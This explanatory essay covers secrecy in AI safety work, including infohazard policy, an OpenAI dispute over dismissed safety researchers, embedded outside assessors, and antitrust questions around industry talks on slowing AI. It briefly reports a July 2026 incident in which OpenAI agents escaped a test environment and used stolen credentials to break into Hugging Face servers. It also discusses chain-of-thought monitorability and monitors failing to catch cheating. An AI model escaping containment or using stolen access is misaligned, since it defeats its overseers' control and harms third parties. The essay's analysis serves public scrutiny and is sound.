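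*Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, posted by porby in September 2022, describes the problem from outside these organisations. Suppose an independent researcher wants to start a safety project that draws on an obscure idea for improving AI. The researcher can't find any related safety work, perhaps because nobody has tried it or because three teams are doing it in secret. Asking on a public forum would advertise the idea. Someone with well-placed friends could ask them privately, but a newcomer may not have those contacts.

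porby suggested a shared repository that would be easy to submit work to and hard to read. A few trusted people would have broad access, and would tell contributors when their projects overlapped. porby then asked about a dozen people in the field. They thought it might be useful if it caught on, but it didn't solve a problem that any of them had, and none was keen to run it. porby also came to expect that people at large organisations would submit only what they were willing to publish anyway.

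The scenarios were hypothetical, so they don't show how much work people have duplicated. That would be hard to find out, since two teams secretly working on the same thing wouldn't know about each other. The lack of volunteers is firmer evidence. A system for sharing secrets needs well-informed, trusted people to spend time on it, and they usually have their own research to do.

### Keeping timelines private

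People in AI safety also disagree about whether to keep their timelines (estimates of when AGI will arrive) private. A 2019 LessWrong post criticised people for predicting AGI soon on little evidence and discussing strategy in private. A commenter who worked at MIRI, but was speaking personally, compared the situation to the early days of nuclear physics, when they thought it would have been sensible for scientists to be secretive about whether nuclear weapons were possible, because open discussion could have helped someone build them. Similarly, they argued, if you expect AGI soon because you think technologies X and Y will fit together, announcing this makes it more likely that somebody tries to combine them. The commenter admitted that secrecy had a drawback, since someone else might already know that X and Y don't fit.

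Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that forecasters could publish their probabilities, say a 30% chance of AGI within ten years, and state roughly how much these depend on technical ideas that must stay private. They could then publish the rest of their reasoning, such as how long earlier technologies took.

This commenter also listed what the field loses when people keep quiet about timelines. Safety researchers are more likely to be wrong if nobody checks their reasoning, and may then choose less relevant projects. People across the field waste effort reconstructing each other's arguments and working out whom to trust. They have no common knowledge of what everyone expects, which makes it harder to coordinate. Outsiders, including other AI researchers, find the field less credible. The commenter added that if the private reasoning is wrong, publishing it does little harm, because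 it won't help anyone build AGI. The MIRI employee agreed with this last point.

The nuclear analogy is convincing when applied to the idea of combining X with Y, but much less so when applied to a date. An engineer can't build anything from "probably within ten years", although a confident forecast might attract more people to the race. MIRI eventually published dates itself. In the 2024 update, Malo reported a poll of most of its researchers, whose median estimate for AGI was nine years away. Publishing this estimate was close to the 2019 compromise, and far from discouraging Taylor's blog post.

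Private discussion had also left governance and technical researchers with different assumptions about how hard it would be to make AI safe. Someone who got access to a small sample of unpublished documents on AI governance found that the writers all seemed to assume a reasonable investment in safety would make a competitive AI safe. Meanwhile, technical researchers were discussing whether any feasible investment would be enough, or whether the world would have to slow or stop AI development. If the sample was representative, the governance researchers were planning for a much easier problem than the one the technical researchers were discussing.

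### Dangerous findings and ordinary facts

Whether something is an infohazard depends on what a reader could do with it. Someone who learns how to halve the cost of training can build a more powerful model, but knowing that MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 doesn't help anyone do so. MIRI published that figure, its main sources of money and the failure of its largest project while keeping its technical work private. Conjecture made the same distinction explicitly, limiting its policy to "infohazards, not PR hazards, reputational hazards".

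Organisations can also disclose mistakes and alliances without revealing private research. Suppose an organisation spends two years on a secret algorithm because nobody has the authority to cancel the project. It can publish how long the project lasted, what it cost and who can now cancel such projects, without describing the algorithm. Two organisations can likewise announce that they share private research, or that they have agreed to support a bill. They may have other reasons for silence, such as a donor's privacy or a lawsuit, but calling the information an infohazard doesn't strengthen those reasons.

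Ordinary facts sometimes give away a finding. One participant in the 2019 discussion gave the example of the Space Shuttle. The United States said the shuttle would save money, which was obviously untrue, so the Soviet Union concluded that it must have a secret use and built a copy. Similarly, a safety organisation that suddenly hired four chip designers might reveal what it was working on. It could leave those four jobs out of its annual report, say it had left something out for safety reasons, and still publish its total spending.

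Retrospectives on failed research are harder, because the most useful part may be the technical reason for the failure. Another suggestion from 2019 would help. If Alice can't show Bob her reasons, she can show them to Carol, whom they both trust, and Carol can tell Bob whether the danger is real. Critics of forced disclosure had worried that, without such an option, an honest Alice would have to choose between spreading something dangerous and looking like a liar.

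### Closed doors at AI companies

AI companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) introduced the term "safety hoarding" for keeping important safety research private for commercial gain. A company might want customers to think only its models are safe, or it might hide a safety method it considers too expensive to use. According to the post, most unpublished work probably has more ordinary explanations. Writing a good paper takes time, and many small engineering improvements don't seem worth one.

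The evidence came mostly from individual staff. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that the company published most of its research on existential risk, while Steven Adler, a former employee, had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risk. The Financial Times had reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A senior Anthropic researcher said that staff there were generally very free to publish, but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort.

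One commenter pointed out that much of the companies' safety research is on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to check), which also helps make models more capable. A company could honestly call such a method dangerous to release and also be glad that its competitors don't have it. Outsiders who are told only that the work is sensitive can't tell which reason led the company to withhold it.

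*On closed-door AI safety research* recommended supporting the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A reader asked about the forum's staff numbers, its budget and whom it answered to. The author conceded that they should have checked how effective the forum was before recommending it. Even a very effective forum would mainly help the companies, and an independent researcher like porby would still be guessing.

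The post also suggested that outside auditors could read all of a company's safety research under a confidentiality agreement and confirm that the company was publishing what it safely could. Conjecture's staff, by contrast, consult trusted outsiders only about work they already want to publish, so nobody outside the company reviews a decision to keep something secret.

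## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the newspaper's account, in which unnamed sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI accuses them of breaking clear rules. They reply that they were doing their jobs, partly under rules that OpenAI was still writing. Outside auditors can check a company's private research only if people inside the company share and explain it, as Korbak was doing for METR not long before his dismissal.

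### From the Hugging Face break-in to the dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees popularised.

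Three events in September matter for the dispute. On 1 September, The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that had raised worries about whether people could still monitor the model. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By 22 September, about a week before the dismissals, OpenAI had published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one of these principles was that the company should get time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

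### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, OpenAI said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken trust. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. But Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

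On 9 October, the day after the researchers published their reply, OpenAI posted a second statement. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes OpenAI's claim that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also denied retaliation, and ABC News quotes it as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

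An employer can have good reasons for saying so little, since details might invade someone's privacy, come up in a lawsuit or spread the same information further. Still, OpenAI could have stated whether each person had sent information outside the company and whether a manager had approved it. Without those facts, readers can't distinguish a researcher who sent out the recipe for training a new model from one who answered METR's question a day before the lawyers had reviewed the answer.

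### The researchers' reply

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter of 8 October to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee. They answered several accusations and wrote that the company's handling of the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

The three researchers denied leaking to The Information and said they didn't know who had. They also said they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor. They were responding to rumours among staff, as OpenAI hadn't publicly given the leak as a reason for dismissing them.

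The researchers wrote that the investigation involving METR was unprecedented and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". They said Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood. In a separate post, quoted by Forlini, Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

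OpenAI's account of "clear policies" and the researchers' account of unfinished ones could both be accurate. Suppose OpenAI had a firm rule against discussing unreleased models with outsiders, and METR asked why a monitor had failed to raise the alarm. If the honest answer involved an unreleased model, the rule would forbid giving it, but the investigation wouldn't be worth much without it. If nobody had written down which consideration takes priority, the technical contact would have to guess, and a manager who read the messages a month later might disagree.

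Balesni was leading work with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, this work took place in discussion with board members and senior executives. Balesni understood that senior people supported it. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Material therefore did leave the company, and Balesni made at least some of the decisions about what counted as sensitive. A colleague acting in good faith could have judged differently what was sensitive. OpenAI has not said publicly whether executives had approved the work.

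Balesni's own post on X was much harsher than the letter. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". This claim concerns the company's motives, which are harder to establish than whether a manager saw a document before it went out.

Wang says the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. The two inboxes appeared as one, so she couldn't see whom a message was meant for. She says she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. OpenAI should be able to confirm or refute most of this by checking its IT requests and asking the executive.

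Wang's explanation involves no outside safety organisation. Either she left something out, or the Journal's sources attributed to all three people what only one or two had allegedly done. Either way, OpenAI's phrase about mishandling sensitive information may cover quite different conduct, and it would be a mistake to treat the three dismissals as one event with one cause.

The researchers also mentioned a rumour that somebody had shared a board-level memo. They believed it was based on a mistake, but nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them, so they hadn't had a chance to respond. Neither side has said publicly which messages or documents OpenAI objected to, who received them, or how the policies that the three supposedly broke were worded, so outsiders can't tell from the published statements who is right.

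### Why the work happened in private

Current AI models often write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. A person or another AI system can read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Monitorability is how well this checking works. It gets worse if a model's written reasoning stops reflecting how the model reaches its answers, or if a new design moves the reasoning into internal numbers that nobody can read. Monitorability had already dropped in OpenAI's Astra-class models, and Korbak had been looking for the cause.

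No company can easily keep its models' reasoning readable on its own. Suppose two rivals could each make a model 20% cheaper to run by letting it reason in a form that people can't read. Each would be willing to keep the readable version if the other did too, but a company that did so alone would lose customers. The rivals need an agreement and a way to tell whether both are keeping it. Their researchers would have to settle on a test of monitorability, compare results for models still in training, and describe the banned designs precisely enough for everyone to recognise them. Companies normally hide most of this from competitors, and agreements between competitors raise antitrust questions.

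The general problem was already public. Before they joined OpenAI, the three researchers had started a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, with authors from across the industry. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had also publicly called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", and wanted to prevent a race towards designs that nobody can monitor. This makes it easier to believe Balesni's claim that senior people supported the work, but they could have supported the goal without approving a particular document for a particular recipient.

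METR's reasons for close contact were more practical. An evaluator that receives thousands of pages of logs needs someone who can explain what they record and which ones are missing. METR's May risk report relied on months of restricted access, which would have been hard to repeat for the Hugging Face investigation because it went from OpenAI's disclosure to a finished report in under two months. Korbak and colleagues thought close communication was essential to building trust with outsiders.

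They wanted researchers to keep working in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways" with each other and with outside organisations. This is mostly a defence of private channels rather than a demand for radical transparency. A researcher who can ring METR and speak freely is coordinating more openly than one who has to go through a lawyer, but the public learns nothing from either conversation. The letter doesn't name the other companies or describe the commitments they were discussing.

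### What could have been public, and when

Radical transparency would have required OpenAI to justify each secret. Some parts of the work had good reasons and others had hardly any.

| Part of the work | Earliest reasonable disclosure | What could stay private |
|---|---|---|
| METR's role in the Hugging Face investigation | At the start | Weaknesses that Hugging Face hadn't yet fixed |
| The rules on what staff could tell METR | At the start, with a dated note of each change | Examples involving unreleased models |
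| The existence of cross-company talks on monitorability | At the start, if the other companies agreed | Each company's negotiating position |
| The draft commitments | After the companies signed, or after the talks failed | Technical details of new designs |
| What OpenAI staff sent to other companies | Afterwards, as a list with dates and approvals | The documents themselves |
| The reasons for the dismissals | After the investigation, if the researchers consented | The confidential information and other people's emails |

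Announcing the talks is the most debatable of these. Once outsiders know companies are negotiating, executives may posture, and a company that walks away will look reckless even if it had a sound objection. The researchers' complaint that the article in The Information undermined their work is some evidence that publicity can damage private negotiations, although they didn't explain how. An official announcement would probably have done less damage than the leak, because it could have left out the technique.

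Such an announcement would also have protected Balesni. If OpenAI had publicly stated in August that it had asked staff to discuss monitorability with other companies, it could hardly have objected later to the discussions themselves. The dispute would then have been only about what he sent. A list of documents, even an internal one, would have narrowed the dispute further by recording who approved each one.

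Much of this would have helped only if OpenAI had done it before anything went wrong. By October the company was defending itself, its former employees had their reputations to protect, and anything either side released was bound to look selective.

### Would a published rule have prevented the dispute?

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, promises to protect staff from retaliation for raising concerns in good faith and sets out channels for doing so. In a background note, OpenAI adds that employees have the right to report to government agencies, and that it has run an anonymous line for complaints since April 2024. But explaining logs to METR and drafting an agreement with a researcher at a rival company are ordinary work that involves outsiders, not ways of raising a concern, so a promise to protect whistleblowers does little to settle what the email may contain.

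OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* comes closer to what the researchers asked for, since it describes the confidentiality and publication terms for outside testers. Such terms cover what testers may do with the information they receive. The researchers wanted an equivalent rule for staff, and asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess".

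A fairly simple rule could do this. For example, a technical contact might be free to send an evaluator any log from the incident under investigation, but need written approval from a named manager to share anything about an unreleased model. The manager would have to answer within two working days, and both organisations would keep a record of what was shared. If Korbak had worked under such a rule, he or OpenAI could have shown whether he had approval.

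A clear rule would have helped Balesni less. It can name the person who decides what is sensitive, but negotiations between companies constantly raise unanticipated questions, and he might have needed several approvals a day. Wang's problem was a shared inbox, to which a rule about outsiders is irrelevant. Whoever spoke to The Information presumably knew that OpenAI wouldn't approve. So a clear rule would probably have prevented or reduced the argument over METR, helped somewhat with the cross-company work, and made no difference to the rest.

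Most of that benefit comes from writing the rule down, even if only employees can read it. Publishing it also helps outsiders judge later accusations. OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, after it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for alleged leaking. Some of the complaints were about conversations with people outside the company, including someone at a think tank. Aschenbrenner replied that such conversations were normal at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, reports that several dozen former colleagues confirmed this. With a published rule, outsiders wouldn't have had to rely on former colleagues' memories.

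Publishing a rule also has drawbacks. Lawyers who know that journalists and regulators will read it are likely to write a narrow one, and people who used to settle things by phone will have to wait for a form. An investigation like METR's might then take four months instead of two. Researchers who value informal contact could be worse off, although they would at least know what the rule allowed.

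Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals exposed the danger of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. This holds even if OpenAI had excellent grounds, because the public has only the company's word for it, and the company wrote the rules, employed the researchers and investigated their conduct. A short public finding by the Safety and Security Committee would have been better evidence than another press statement, though the committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which has a large stake in the company.

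### The November terms for outside assessors

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to stop working with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. But on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' inner workings). METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the systems that monitor models.

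One of the new protocols covers conversations with employees, which is close to what Korbak had been doing. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's description of how it works. If an engineer told someone from Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

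This gives employees less reason to worry that a casual remark will end up in a report. It also gives OpenAI a veto over anything that Apollo can learn only by talking to people, although readers will know when the company has used it. But the rule covers only what Apollo may publish, so employees still need to know what they may tell Apollo. Nor does it cover a researcher negotiating with a rival company, who isn't talking to an assessor.

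Apollo's terms on redactions are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is free to explain such limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as essential to the arrangement. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI.

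Transluce published the conditions of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, three days before OpenAI's announcement. Under these conditions, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, and disagreements can also go to the committee. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of employees.

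That is well short of what Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought so, and Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable. Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but read OpenAI's failure to mention Altman's pledge as a sign that the company was retreating from it. The researchers' second fear, of narrower access, is therefore harder to dismiss than their first. The new terms are narrower than the pledge, but outsiders can't tell whether they are also narrower than the earlier terms without knowing what METR could see in the summer.

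Transluce has promised to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Its six weeks at OpenAI were due to begin in early December, so that account can't be complete before January 2027.

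## Talks on slowing AI development, and antitrust law

In the United States, competing AI companies that agree to slow down by holding back their products may be breaking antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses. Charities and campaign groups mostly avoid this problem. The companies therefore have good reason to be careful about what they discuss with each other, but also an excuse for disclosing little about those discussions. In September 2026 the press revealed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had held unannounced talks about a shared safety body, and some of their customers sued within days.

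### From the petition to the lawsuit

The idea behind the talks was already public. In July Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, proposed an organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release, with industry paying most of the cost. He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American brokers under federal supervision. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported two rival public proposals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency that could block a release, while Altman wanted a US-led international forum to certify companies and countries.

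The Hugging Face break-in made the subject more urgent. Altman paused training at OpenAI and told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The signers included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later there were more than 1,200 signers, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, a much smaller request than asking their employers to slow down immediately.

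Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that by 2 September Google DeepMind and Anthropic were openly arguing for industry-led safety standards, and that leading companies wanted more coordination on the pace of AI development. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that three state lawmakers had gone further and called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

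On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, publicly agreed the same day. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press that Amodei also wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

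The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* then revealed that the three companies had been talking before Amodei's essay appeared. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said they had lasted several weeks and needed no waiver, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The subscribers filed their lawsuit on 18 September.

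The companies had first wanted federal oversight of the new body, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they now planned to go ahead without federal oversight.

| What outsiders learned | Who disclosed it | When in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's proposal for a standards body | Hassabis | July |
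| The petition and its signers | The signers | 28 July |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown and a waiver | Amodei | 12 September |
| The three companies' talks | The Information, from unnamed sources; OpenAI then confirmed them | Mid-September |
| How long the talks had lasted | OpenAI | 15 September |
| The plan to proceed without government oversight | The Information, from unnamed sources | 24 September |
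| Minutes, draft rules and anything said about pace | Nobody | Still private |

The same three companies had also worked together against Chinese competitors copying their models. Outsiders learned of this from unnamed sources too, through Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies haven't decided what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

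*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary in Chinese by 李, gives a fuller account of the second leak. The White House reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The companies were still debating whether the new body should run tests itself, since a centre inside the Commerce Department already does some. They didn't expect its first evaluations to cover Meta or most developers of open models. Some people in the industry worried that the standards would become a barrier to smaller competitors.

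The companies' list of possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The companies hadn't yet approached everyone on the list. No launch had been reported by early December.

None of these reported functions is an agreement to slow down. A common format for reporting incidents wouldn't delay any company's next model, but requiring every model to pass a three-month test might. The companies haven't disclosed whether the talks also covered the pace of development, which is the most important fact in the lawsuit.

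### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, bans agreements between separate businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts ask whether the evidence shows that the businesses committed themselves to a common plan, even if they signed or wrote nothing.

Suppose companies A and B each plan to release a model in March. A's tests go badly, so A postpones to June. B now feels less pressure and postpones as well. They have behaved alike without agreeing, which is legal. But if A tells B that it will wait until June provided B does, and B agrees, they have an agreement even if it is unwritten. The case is harder to classify if A publicly says that everyone ought to wait, B publicly says that it likes the idea, and both then wait. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour alone isn't enough to start a case, and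 that plaintiffs also need facts that make an agreement plausible.

Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, are illegal whatever the reason. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. Safety doesn't automatically count as such a benefit. An engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

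AI companies could probably defend a shared safety test under antitrust law more easily than a shared delay. Comparable test results help customers choose between products, so the test may help competition. With a delay, the companies would have to defend an agreement whose purpose was to compete less.

Encouragement from officials wouldn't protect them either. In a 1940 case about oil companies propping up petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that government employees' tacit approval gave no immunity. An informal request from the White House or a letter from three state lawmakers therefore wouldn't give them the immunity that a law could.

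### Why speaking in public gives no immunity

Valassis and News America were the only two publishers of the coupon booklets that came with American Sunday newspapers. By 2004 they were in a price war. That July, the head of Valassis said on an earnings call, a public conference call for investors, how it could end. Valassis would stop trying to win back lost market share, and would ask News America's customers for at least $6 per thousand copies of a full-page advertisement. If News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers, the price war would resume.

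The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, treated this as an invitation to collude. Investors had a legitimate interest in the company's strategy, but the FTC thought Valassis had no good business reason to announce this much detail and did so to reach its rival. Valassis settled in 2006 without admitting wrongdoing and agreed not to make such invitations again.

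The FTC didn't claim that News America had accepted the invitation. It relied on a different law, the FTC Act, which lets it act against an invitation alone. Private plaintiffs can't sue under that law, so the AI subscribers have to prove an actual agreement.

The Valassis case shows that speaking in public does not protect competitors from antitrust action. But it is only partly comparable to Amodei's essay. Valassis named a price, a market share and a punishment, whereas Amodei argued for a policy and asked the government to make the necessary talks lawful.

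### The subscribers' case

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini brought *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money. They want a court order ending the alleged agreement and treble damages, which are three times the loss. If slower progress had cost ten million subscribers $2 each a month for a year, the loss would be $240 million and the award $720 million.

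Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that nearly all the plaintiffs' evidence is what executives said in public. The plaintiffs used no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the plan was legally risky, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent.

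The evidence of an agreement to slow down looks weak. Executives can support an essay without committing to anything, and none of the quoted replies contains a date or a length of delay. Lehane's confirmation of private talks is better evidence of contact, but Lehane was describing safety work with Anthropic and Google and didn't mention SpaceXAI, which seems to be a defendant mainly because Musk publicly agreed with Amodei.

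The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control its safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

No ruling had been reported by early December. The companies will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that public statements like these don't make an agreement plausible. If the judge refuses, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which could expose the companies' private statements.

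### Nonprofits have a weaker excuse

Three policy groups that agree to back the same bill aren't restraining trade, since they don't sell competing products. Even businesses are generally free to lobby the government together, under a doctrine the Supreme Court set out in a 1961 case about railroads campaigning against truckers. The ten organisations that wanted a pause could publish a joint letter calling for one without much antitrust risk.

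Nonprofits such as the engineers' society aren't exempt, however. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers had publicised the boycott widely and said it would improve the defence that poor people received, but neither the publicity nor this aim made it legal.

Among AI safety organisations, evaluators are the most likely to face antitrust problems. If METR and Apollo Research agreed on a minimum fee, or agreed not to test a company's models until it gave both of them better access, they would need a lawyer. Instead, each could publish the access it requires and decide separately whether to accept less. Policy and campaign groups very rarely face this problem, so antitrust is a poor reason for them to coordinate in private.

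### A waiver, guidance or neither

Amodei's request for a waiver met criticism in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

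Law360 reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a "broad" exemption, but Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. Law360 may be describing companies other than Amodei's, or the reporter and Amodei may have used the words differently. The companies could clear this up by publishing their requests.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety reasons needed special protection. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from regulators. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting officials weigh competition against safety at all, because they might then have to consider every other social goal too. The answers were anonymous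 and the Chamber gave no counts, so they are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks the companies already have more room to cooperate than one would expect from the argument over a waiver (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Several of the Chamber's experts recommended an existing procedure, the business review letter. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan and then publishes both the request and the reply. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but the companies would have a public record of what they proposed and what they ruled out.

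Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, reduces treble damages to ordinary damages for standards bodies that notify the government of their work. The government publishes a notice of each notification. The law protects the standards body rather than the companies taking part, and it requires open and balanced procedures, which three companies meeting privately would struggle to demonstrate. Both legal options offer some reassurance in exchange for disclosure, so they suit radical transparency better than a private assurance would.

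Regulators could also put general guidance in their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which date from 2000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the Justice Department and the FTC were updating those guidelines.

### The charge of a corporate scheme

By then, many people were suspicious of the companies' motives. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

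Alexander distinguishes several versions of the charge. Some people think the companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful, or to distract from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular version is regulatory capture, the idea that if AI is dangerous, the government may trust only a few large companies with it and ban everyone else.

Alexander's point about worried researchers with no company ties rests partly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10% or more. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

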